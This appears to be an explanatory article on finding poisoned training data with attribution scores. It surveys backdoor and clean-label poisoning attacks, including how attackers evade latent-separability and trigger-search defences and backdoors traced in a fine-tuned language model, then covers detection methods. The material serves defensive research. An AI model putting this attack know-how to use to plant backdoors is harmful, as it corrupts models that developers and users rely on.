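# Detecting Poisoned Training Examples with Attribution Scores and Dense-Block Search

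## Poisoned training data and what a defender tries to find

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters a small number of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. The attacker doesn't need access to the computers that train the model. Developers collect much of their data automatically, from websites and users they know nothing about. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can put corrupted files online and wait for a bot to collect them.

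*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a small attack on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny colour photographs with 50,000 training images divided evenly among ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. The attack adds a small red square to a random 1% of these images (500) and labels them all as class "0". A model trained on this data learns to associate the square with that class. It still classifies ordinary photographs correctly, but anyone who pastes a red square into a photograph can make the model predict class "0".

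This is a backdoor attack, a type of poisoning that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger, here the red square. The 500 altered images are the poisoned examples, and the defender wants to find them among the 49,500 clean ones. Routine testing doesn't reveal the attack because the test images contain no red squares.

Many defences look for training examples that seem out of place. Data attribution instead gives each training example a score that estimates how much it changes a particular model output. An attack fails unless its poisoned examples change some output, so attribution scores may expose them even when they look ordinary.

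### What the attacker controls

The red-square attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning the attacker changes both the contents and the labels of the poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), only 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, equal to 5% of one class, were enough to make a model misclassify about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger.

But a horse labeled "dog" is easy to notice in a dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. They then inspected the images whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability. About 20 of the top 300 were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

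A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. This barely works on its own. Turner and colleagues found that even at 25% poisoning, only one class passed 50% success, because a model can classify a normal picture of a bird without learning the trigger. They then distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, which made the bird harder to recognise and the trigger easier to learn than the bird. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisons only 0.05% of the training set and requires the attacker to know only some representative examples of the target class.

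Unlike either sort of backdoor, a triggerless targeted attack does not require the attacker to tamper with the input once the model is in use. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag as safe. The attacker picks the bag beforehand and makes barely visible changes to a few training images. Human reviewers label those images correctly, and the bag itself goes through the scanner unaltered.

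Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built such attacks by what they call feature collision. Let *t* be the target image, *b* an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants, and *f(x)* the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from image *x*. The poisoned image is then

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - b\|^2 .$$

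The first term pulls the poisoned image towards the target in the network's internal representation, and the second keeps the image looking like *b* to a human. When the model learns to put *p* in the class of *b*, it tends to put the target there too. If the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network, one poisoned image succeeded in all 1,099 trials. If the victim retrained all the layers, the attack needed about 50 images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Geiping and colleagues later made triggerless attacks work on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, by altering 0.1% of the images.

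| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Input at time of use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | Attacker alters some | Attacker changes them | Attacker adds the trigger | Inputs with the trigger get the chosen class |
| Clean-label backdoor | Attacker alters some from the target class | Stay correct | Attacker adds the trigger | Inputs with the trigger get the chosen class |
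| Triggerless targeted (clean-label form) | Attacker alters some slightly | Stay correct | Attacker has no control | One input, picked in advance, gets the wrong class |

The vocabulary is less settled for language models. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some papers call an attack "stealthy" when its poison is hard to detect, and others when the attacker needs to poison only a small share of the data. "Poisoning" sometimes also covers tampering with the training procedure, in which case the victim receives a finished model and there may be no poisoned dataset to search.

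### What the defender has to work with

The choice of method depends on what the defender holds besides a suspect model and its data.

Some defenders have only the training set. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) describes a defender who controls training and can see every example, but cannot assume that any particular example is clean. This defender has no independent clean data and no test input containing the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains why some older defences do not work in this setting. They judge a training example by its effect on the model's general performance, which a backdoor does not change.

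Attribution scores offer a way around the problem because the training set already contains inputs with the trigger, even if nobody knows which ones. The defender can measure how training examples affect one another and look for a dense block, which is a group whose members strongly support each other.

Other defenders have already seen the model produce a bad output, and can search for the training examples that pushed the model towards it. This works for triggerless attacks as well as backdoors. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, reason that an attacker who can add only a few examples needs each one to have a large influence, so the target output should have an unusual number of very influential training examples. Their defender doesn't need clean data or to know which output is bad, only a list of outputs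 to check. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) applies the same approach to a fine-tuned language model, tracing a prompt that triggers the backdoor to the poisoned instructions.

A defender with even a small set of trusted clean data can use further methods. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, assume the defender has between 250 and 2,000 clean images for CIFAR-10, which could be photographed and labeled in-house. They give these images random labels and train on them, with a heavy weight, alongside the data being checked. The random labels break the ordinary link between image and class but leave the link between trigger and class intact. Examples that the model can still fit are therefore suspected of being poisoned.

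### Measuring a search

Suppose an attacker poisons 750 of 50,000 training examples, and a defender ranks all 50,000 by suspicion and flags the top 5,000. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the defender flags. If the 5,000 include every poisoned example, recall is 100%, but precision is 750 out of 5,000, or 15%, the highest possible with that many flags. Removing all the flagged examples would discard at least 4,250 clean ones.

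Whether that is a bad result depends on how much the clean examples contributed to the model's accuracy. Khaddaj and colleagues removed exactly this proportion in a dirty-label experiment with 1.5% poison. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, fell from 86.64% to 85.05%. The attack success rate fell from 87.94% to 0.81%. For a backdoor, this rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. For a triggerless attack, it is the share of attempts in which the chosen target gets the attacker's label.

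High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate. The poison rate in *Narcissus* is equivalent to 25 images in a training set of 50,000. A search that catches 95% of 500 poisoned examples also misses 25, which could still be enough for an equally efficient attack to succeed.

Papers on image backdoors often report the true positive rate, which is the same as recall, and the false positive rate, the share of clean examples wrongly flagged. The false positive rate can make a method look better than it is when poison is rare. In a comparison in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a detector called PSBD caught all the poison in a CIFAR-10 set with 1% poisoned examples, at a false positive rate of 11.31%. It therefore flagged about 5,600 clean images along with the 500 poisoned ones, a precision of roughly 8%.

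Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers also grade the ranking as a whole. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one; a random ranking scores 50%. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall, and a random ranking scores about the poison rate, here 1.5%. If a ranking puts 4,250 clean examples first, then all 750 poisoned ones, then the rest, its AUROC is 91%, since each poisoned example outranks 45,000 of the 49,250 clean ones. Its AUPRC is only about 8%. A defender working down that list would check thousands of clean examples before reaching a poisoned one, so AUPRC is more informative when poison is rare. Hammoudeh and Lowd report AUPRC and Khaddaj and colleagues report AUROC, so their figures can't be compared directly.

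Researchers also plant backdoors to test attribution methods, because they then know which training examples are poisoned. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses a 1% backdoor and measures how many of the relevant poisoned examples each method retrieves for a triggered query.

### Searching for outliers

The older approach looks for examples with unusual internal representations, the numbers that the network's later layers compute from each input. The activation clustering method of Chen and colleagues trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's output for every training example, and splits the outputs within each class into two clusters. Clean classes tend to split about evenly. A much smaller second cluster suggests poison, because the network uses different features to give those examples the same label as the rest of the class.

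Tran and colleagues use a spectral signature instead. Within each class they find the direction *v* along which the representations vary most, and give example *i* the score

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2 ,$$

where *R(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its representation and *R̄* the class average. They remove the highest scorers and retrain. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many from every class. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses a close variant of this score.

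The method works because the trigger predicts the label so well that training amplifies it. The supporting theorem guarantees separation when the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the spread of each group and ε is the poisoned fraction of the class. This condition is harder to meet when less of the class is poisoned, because the squared distance must reach 120σ² at 5% poison and 600σ² at 1%.

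Attackers can also try to keep that distance small. The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) lie close to clean ones in the network's representations. The paper tested the spectral method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method was told which class to search and allowed to flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, although flagging 135 at random would have caught about 17. Filtering of this sort also did little better than guessing against the triggerless attack of Geiping and colleagues. Results for subtle triggers are more mixed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the representations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel, but Tran and colleagues had success with single-pixel triggers on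 the same dataset.

Detection from representations has improved considerably since then, at least for defenders with clean data. The method of Yang and colleagues uses 30 trusted images per class to find the part of each representation that can be reconstructed from clean images, then searches the remainder for patterns that many examples share. Across twelve backdoor attacks, it caught over 99.5% of the poisoned examples on average, with false positive rates below 2%. In every dataset, each of the eight older detectors in the comparison failed on at least one attack. The method assumes that the attacker has a single target class.

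A deeper problem with searching for odd-looking examples is that a planted trigger can resemble a natural feature of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet without changing the labels, and the resulting model leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but legitimate, as are plenty of other pictures. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the original ImageNet, where nobody had planted anything. They argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. They assume that the trigger has a stronger effect than any other feature that appears in equally many examples, where a feature's effect is how much adding one more training example that contains it raises the model's output on other such examples. Testing this requires an estimate of how each training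 example affects each output.

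## How attribution scores are computed

The most direct way to get an attribution score is to leave one training example out, train the model again and compare the outputs. Let *S* be the training set, *z<sub>i</sub>* the example to leave out, and *f(z<sub>j</sub>; S)* the output on example *z<sub>j</sub>* of a model trained on *S*. The leave-one-out effect of *z<sub>i</sub>* on *z<sub>j</sub>* is

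$$f(z_j;\, S) - f(z_j;\, S \setminus z_i),$$

where the second term comes from a model trained without *z<sub>i</sub>*. A positive value means that *z<sub>i</sub>* raises the output.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces the comparison of models trained with and without an example back to statisticians looking for outliers in linear regression. Doing this for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 retrainings, one for each omitted image. Even that would not be enough, because training involves random choices that make networks differ even when trained on identical data, and this variation can hide the effect of a single image. Averaging 100 runs for each omitted image would take 5 million runs.

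The output *f* is usually the correct-class margin. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. For a training example, the "correct" class is the one given by its label in the dataset. If an attacker has pasted a red square onto a photo of a horse and labeled it class "0", a high margin on that image means the model assigns it to class "0", as the attacker wants.

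### Why removing one poisoned example changes so little

Leave-one-out effects are also misleading when a backdoor works well. If 500 training images carry the red square, a model trained on 499 of them learns the trigger just as thoroughly.

Some invented numbers show how large the distortion can be. Suppose the margin on a triggered image depends on the number *k* of poisoned training examples as

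$$g(k) = 6 - 10\,e^{-k/50}.$$

With no poison the margin is −4 and the attack fails. Adding 500 poisoned examples raises the margin by almost exactly 10, to 6, but removing one of them lowers it by only about 0.000009. All 500 leave-one-out effects sum to less than 0.005. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey describes the same pattern in real models, where a group of related examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects.

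Measuring each example's effect in training sets that lack many of the others avoids this problem. In the invented case, a random half of the data contains about 250 poisoned examples. Removing one of them lowers the margin by about 0.0014, roughly 150 times as much as before.

### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train many models, each on a random subset of the data, and then work out which examples account for the differences in output. Each model provides information about every training example.

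Take four training images, A, B, C and D. A and B carry a trigger, and the output of interest is the margin on a fifth image that also carries it. There are six ways to choose half of the four. Suppose the resulting models give these margins:

| Images in the training half | Margin on the fifth image |
|---|---|
| A, B | 4 |
| A, C | 1 |
| A, D | 1 |
| B, C | 1 |
| B, D | 1 |
| C, D | −2 |

The three halves that contain A have an average margin of 2, and the three without A have an average of 0, so A has a weight of 2. B has the same weight. C and D each have a weight of −2, although neither does any harm, because a half that contains one of them has less room for A and B. The comparison gives each example's own effect minus the average effect of the others. This correction is large with four images, but with 500 equally effective poisoned images among 50,000, it is only about 1% of one poisoned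 image's effect.

Nobody can train on every possible half of 50,000 images, so Ilyas and colleagues use a regression to estimate all the weights together. For the output on *z<sub>j</sub>*, the datamodel is the list of weights

$$w_j = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \big( w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_t} - f(z_j; S_t) \big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|_1 .$$

Here *m* is the number of trained models and *S<sub>t</sub>* is the random subset used for model *t*. The vector **1**<sub>*S<sub>t</sub>*</sub> has one entry per training example, 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if not. Multiplying it by *w* adds up the weights of the examples in the subset, and this sum (plus a constant, omitted here) is the predicted margin. The last term is *λ* times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes the weights of irrelevant examples towards zero. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is itself a training example, the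 regression uses only models that did not train on it.

Without the penalty, a regression on 300,000 models predicted margins less accurately than one on 10,000 models with a well-chosen *λ*.

Ilyas and colleagues say they have little theoretical justification for using a sum of weights to predict what a neural network learns, but it worked very well in their experiments. On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 training runs. When they removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen for their apparent relevance to a particular output, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96.

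Using the margin as the output contributed to this. Over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images were either always right or always wrong across all the models, so a regression on correctness would have had no variation to explain for those images. Least-squares regression also works best when the output's random variation is normally distributed. Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on the same subset and tested several outputs for normality. Correctness, the probability of the correct class and the usual training loss failed the test for almost every image, while the margin was consistent with a normal distribution.

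Large subsets pick out the effects of small groups of examples, such as near-duplicates of one picture, while small subsets are better for large groups. In one experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images, and found that half of these were enough to teach the trigger fully. Adding one more poisoned image made no visible difference, so they repeated the estimate with subsets of 30%. A defender does not know in advance how many examples are poisoned, so may have to try several subset sizes.

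### Influence functions

Gradient-based methods avoid most of the retraining. The gradient of the loss on an example *z*, written ∇*L(z)*, gives how fast the model's error on *z* changes as each parameter changes. An influence function uses gradients to estimate how slightly reweighting one training example would affect the model.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the derivation. Let *θ\** be the parameters that minimise the average training loss *J(θ)* over *n* examples. Now reduce the weight of example *z<sub>i</sub>* by a small amount *ε*. At the new minimum *θ(ε)*, the gradients balance:

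$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon \, \nabla L(z_i, \theta(\varepsilon)).$$

Differentiating both sides at *ε* = 0 gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*),$$

where *H* is the Hessian of *J*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing the example entirely corresponds to *ε* = 1/*n*. The loss on *z<sub>j</sub>* should then rise by about

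$$\frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(z_j, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_i, \theta^*).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the training gradient, which gives the pull of *z<sub>i</sub>* on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is largest in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient for *z<sub>j</sub>* then converts the parameter change into a change in loss. If the result is positive, *z<sub>i</sub>* supports the model's behaviour on *z<sub>j</sub>*.

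A simple case is a model with a single parameter that fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by squared error. Its best value is their average, 4. Without the 10 the average drops to 2, but the influence function predicts 2.5 because it starts from the fit to the full dataset and assumes the parameter changes linearly as the 10 is removed. This error shrinks as the dataset grows.

A neural network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Iterative methods can approximate the product of *H*<sup>−1</sup> and a gradient without building *H*. The Hessian may also have no inverse, since training rarely ends at a clean minimum. Researchers therefore often replace it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small constant, known as damping, to its diagonal.

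EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates this Gauss–Newton Hessian in a form that is easy to invert. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block by combining two much smaller matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the resulting directions. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have two million.

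Influence functions have a reputation for being unreliable in deep networks because they often disagree with leave-one-out retraining. Bae and colleagues found that most of the disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things. Leave-one-out retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function stays close to the existing network, held there by the damping term. It also excludes the effect of training for longer. The estimates agreed well with a form of retraining that respects these conditions, and the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller in most networks. A defender with a suspect model arguably cares most about how that existing model behaves.

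Saturation is still a problem because, with the usual classification loss, the gradient on a training example shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gives to that example's label. If nothing else changed, a poisoned image that the model fits with 99.9% confidence would have a gradient a thousand times smaller than at the start of training, when *p<sub>i</sub>* is near zero. Renormalised scores deal with this by dividing by the gradient's length. Rescaled influence functions address influence functions' related tendency to underestimate the effect of removing examples.

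### TracIn and TRAK

TracIn follows the training process itself. When the model takes a training step on example *z<sub>i</sub>*, its parameters move by −*η*∇*L(z<sub>i</sub>)*, where *η* is the step size. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on *z<sub>j</sub>* by *η* times the product of the two gradients. Adding up over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, gives the score

$$\text{TracIn}(z_i, z_j) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z_j, \theta_t),$$

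where *θ<sub>t</sub>* are the parameters at checkpoint *t* and *η<sub>t</sub>* the step size there. There is no Hessian to invert. Early checkpoints also help with saturation, because they date from a time when the model had not yet learned the trigger and the poisoned examples still had large gradients. The cost is a gradient for every example at every checkpoint.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reduce the problem to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier for which good leave-one-out formulas have existed for decades. They first approximate the trained network by a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. These gradients have as many entries as the network has parameters, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix *P* to get a much shorter vector *φ(z)* = *P*<sup>⊤</sup>∇*f(z)*. Random projections of this kind approximately preserve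 the products between vectors, which are all that the formula needs. If *f(z)* measures the model's support for the label of *z*, the simplified score is

$$\text{TRAK}(z_i, z_j) = \varphi(z_j)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \varphi(z_i) \, (1 - p_i),$$

where the rows of *Φ* are the projected gradients of all the training examples. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the inverse Hessian. TRAK then averages over several trained models and sets small scores to zero. In 2023 it was 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods of similar accuracy.

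| Method | Models to train | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One or more per training example | Random variation between runs; tiny effects when the poison is redundant |
| Datamodel | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Too few models; a linear prediction of a non-linear process |
| Influence function | One | Approximate Hessian; small gradients on well-fitted examples |
| TracIn | One, with checkpoints | Ignores how later training steps change the effect of earlier ones |
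| TRAK | A handful | Linear approximation and random projection |

### The attribution matrix and its cost

A defender with no known bad output needs a score for the effect of every training example on every other. These scores form the attribution matrix *W*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the effect of example *i* on the model's output for example *j*. Column *j* is the datamodel of example *j* and shows which examples support the model's output for it, while row *i* shows how example *i* affects the outputs for all the others. In the toy dataset above, the weights 2, 2, −2 and −2 would make up part of the fifth image's column.

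The diagonal, which would give each example's effect on itself, is zero for datamodels because the regression for *z<sub>j</sub>* uses only training sets that exclude *z<sub>j</sub>*. Influence functions and TracIn produce symmetric matrices, since swapping the two gradients leaves their product unchanged. Datamodel matrices need not be symmetric, so the effect of *z<sub>i</sub>* on *z<sub>j</sub>* may differ from the effect of *z<sub>j</sub>* on *z<sub>i</sub>*.

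For 50,000 training examples, *W* has 2.5 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing it is easy compared with estimating it. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image networks for each experiment. Each network took about 40 seconds, and they ran three at a time on each of 16 V100 data-centre GPUs, so an experiment took roughly a day. Fitting the regressions takes additional time. Ilyas and colleagues had to write their own solver for CIFAR-10 because standard software either ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time.

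Spending a day on 16 GPUs is practical for a small image dataset that someone has good reason to distrust, but the same number of retrainings is impractical for a model that takes weeks to train once. TRAK's core formula takes much less computation. If each projected gradient has 4,000 numbers, the defender stores 200 million numbers for 50,000 examples and can compute any part of the matrix from them when needed.

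### Cost and accuracy in recent work

Scores that take little compute are useful only if their errors don't hide the poisoned examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the error that each step of TRAK adds. The leave-one-out formula's error is smaller than the influence itself by a factor of about √*n*, but the linear approximation can introduce an error as large as the influence. Projecting the gradients from *d* numbers down to *k* multiplies an example's score on itself by *k*/*d*, and its score on an unrelated example by √(*k*/*d*). Going from a million numbers to 10,000 would therefore shrink the signal a hundredfold but the background only tenfold.

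As a result, TRAK does not reproduce the exact ranking of training examples, but very strong influences still stand out from weak ones, which is mostly what a search for poison needs. However, the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most modern networks. The proofs also compare an example's influence on itself with its influence on an unrelated example, but the influence between two poisoned images that share only a small trigger lies somewhere between those two.

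Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) improved the gradient product for language models in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, TrackStar, rescales each gradient using statistics that the training algorithm already keeps, projects it, applies an approximate inverse Hessian and divides by the length of the result. They tested it on factual prompts, such as one asking for Jacques-Louis David's birthplace. For each prompt, they retrieved the highest-scoring training texts, took one further training step on them and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average increase was 0.90% for TrackStar, 0.41% for ordinary keyword search and −0.02% for TRAK. Keyword search was much better at finding texts that state the fact, and its top ten results contained 77% of them, against 50% for TrackStar. But texts that change an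 output are more useful to a defender looking for its cause, whether or not they look relevant.

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea behind datamodels and avoids parameter gradients at scoring time. It keeps the language model fixed rather than retraining it. For each of many random subsets of the training data, it learns a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. It then measures how each adjustment changes the loss on a query and uses a regression to find which training examples account for the changes.

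They judged the results by the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. This method adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each of many random subsets to predict the output of a model trained on that subset. The score measures how well the order of the predicted outputs matches the order of the actual ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The models had between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters.

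| Method | Approach | Linear datamodeling score | Hours for the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Simulated retraining through activations | 0.158–0.179 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | Learned text representations | 0.141–0.159 (three smaller models) | 116.1 (extrapolated) |
| LoGRA | Projected gradients | 0.113–0.127 | 52.3 (extrapolated) |
| GTE | General text similarity | 0.101–0.128 | 3.0 |

The speedup is considerable, but all the scores are low. GTE measures only how similar two texts are and does not use the model, yet it beats LoGRA on the largest model. Similarity would help little against a trigger hidden in otherwise unrelated texts.

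A test with planted data is closer to the problem of finding poison. Dagli and colleagues added copies of mathematics problems from a benchmark to the data for fine-tuning a small language model, so each query had an exact copy to find. They then looked for each copy among the examples with extreme scores. LoGRA alone found 62% of the copies, and LoGRA and STRIDE together found 74%, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

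A backdoor with hundreds of poisoned examples could be harder for STRIDE, because it assumes that only a few training examples matter for any one output. Its largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to score 11.4 million examples. Under the supporting theory, the number of subsets should grow with *s* log(*n*/*s*), where *s* is the number of examples that matter and *n* is the size of the training set. For that training set, this expression is about 617 when 50 examples matter and about 5,000 when 500 poisoned examples do, which is five times the number of subsets used.

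A full attribution matrix for those 11.4 million examples would have 130 trillion entries and take up about 520 terabytes. At this scale it is more practical to compute single columns, each for one suspicious output, so someone first has to choose the behaviour to attribute.

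## Why poisoned examples should form a dense block

A defender with the full attribution matrix still needs to know what pattern to look for, because many large scores have nothing to do with poisoning. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest weights for a given test image tend to look like it. For about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images, most of the people they asked judged that one of these training images came from the same scene.

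Khaddaj and colleagues look for the set of examples that support one another more strongly than those in any other set of the same size. They expect this set to be the poisoned examples because they assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues use the pasted hats and the tennis ball described earlier to argue that every defence needs an assumption. With more careful editing or an image generator, the attacker could make photographs of cats in hats that even a human would find hard to tell from real ones.

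The tennis ball works as a trigger because ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and the model learns from it so readily that pasting a ball into another photograph can change the prediction to "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that deer antlers have the same effect in CIFAR-10. A defender who searched these datasets would find no poison, but an attacker could use the ball or antlers just like a planted trigger.

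Natural triggers of this kind are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 normally trained models from the internet. Existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

An attacker can also build a backdoor from unedited photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) counted how often pairs of objects appear together in ImageNet and in Open Images, another large photograph collection, then looked for objects that appear often and alongside many others. A pencil, for instance, might appear with desks, notebooks and glasses. If the attacker mislabels the photographs that contain a pencil, the pencil becomes a trigger.

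Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalize this argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector must decide whether a training set contains poison. It is given the whole set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. If the data can take infinitely many values, every such detector does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and attack.

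Real images can take a finite but enormous number of values. Suppose the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by up to half, and the detector may be wrong a quarter of the time. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the detector then needs a training set whose size is a number with nearly 3,700 digits. This worst-case bound rules out a detector that works against every attack, but Pichler and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out detecting particular attacks. The bound also disappears if clean and poisoned data never overlap.

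Other theoretical work gets positive results by restricting the attacker or giving the defender more information. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the attacker changes a function's behaviour on one trigger input, and the defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. Defence is possible because the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum show that filtering out poison is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists backdoors, but they assume the learner knows in advance every alteration the attacker might use.

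Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker cannot keep a complicated trigger rule, such as a writing style, secret if the rule entered the model only through the labels of poisoned data. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure. But the defender needs a representative collection of inputs already marked as triggering or not, which someone searching a suspect dataset lacks.

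### What other defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defenses by their assumptions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean images have different internal representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this holds for many existing attacks, then designed attacks for which it fails. Their attacker adds the trigger to a batch of images but leaves some of them correctly labeled, so the model can't fit the data by relying on the trigger alone. The attacker puts weakened and varied versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full-strength version on the finished model, where it is strong enough to overcome the effect of the correctly labeled images.

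Other defences make assumptions about the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that moves images from other classes into a suspect class. A pasted hat looks innocent but is too large to be such a pattern. Wenger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which everyday objects such as sunglasses and bandanas worked as triggers and evaded existing defences.

A defender can instead assume that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. This is reasonable for a dirty-label attack, since a horse labeled "dog" teaches the model nothing useful about dogs. But in a clean-label attack, a bird with a trigger in the corner may well help the model recognise other birds.

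Finally, some defences can certify that no attack below a certain size will succeed. They train separate models on different parts of the data and combine the predictions, so a few poisoned examples can affect only a few of the models. The combined classifier is accurate only if each feature it needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rarer than that, so these defences lose accuracy or certify protection only against very small attacks.

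### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker could not violate without weakening the attack. In their terms, a feature is any rule that gives a yes or no for each input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. The support of a feature, written Φ, is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes. A trigger is a feature whose support is the set of poisoned examples.

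To measure how much a feature matters, they train models on random subsets *S′* of the training set and count the examples in each subset that have the feature. The output function *g(k)* is the average output on an example with the feature when the model has trained on exactly *k* others:

$$g(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z \in \Phi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi \cap S'| = k, \; z \notin S' \,\big].$$

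The condition *z* ∉ *S′* keeps the model from simply memorising the example on which it is being tested. The feature strength is the gain from one more example:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve the model's output on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because another picture with grass in it changes the model's output very little.

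To measure these quantities for the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and sorted the models by the number of poisoned images in each half. As that number increased, the margin rose steadily for images with the square but did not change for clean images.

The experiment covers only a small part of the curve. A random half contains 250 of the 500 poisoned images on average, and about 95% of halves contain between 228 and 272. The slope estimated from these models is therefore the strength near *k* = 250.

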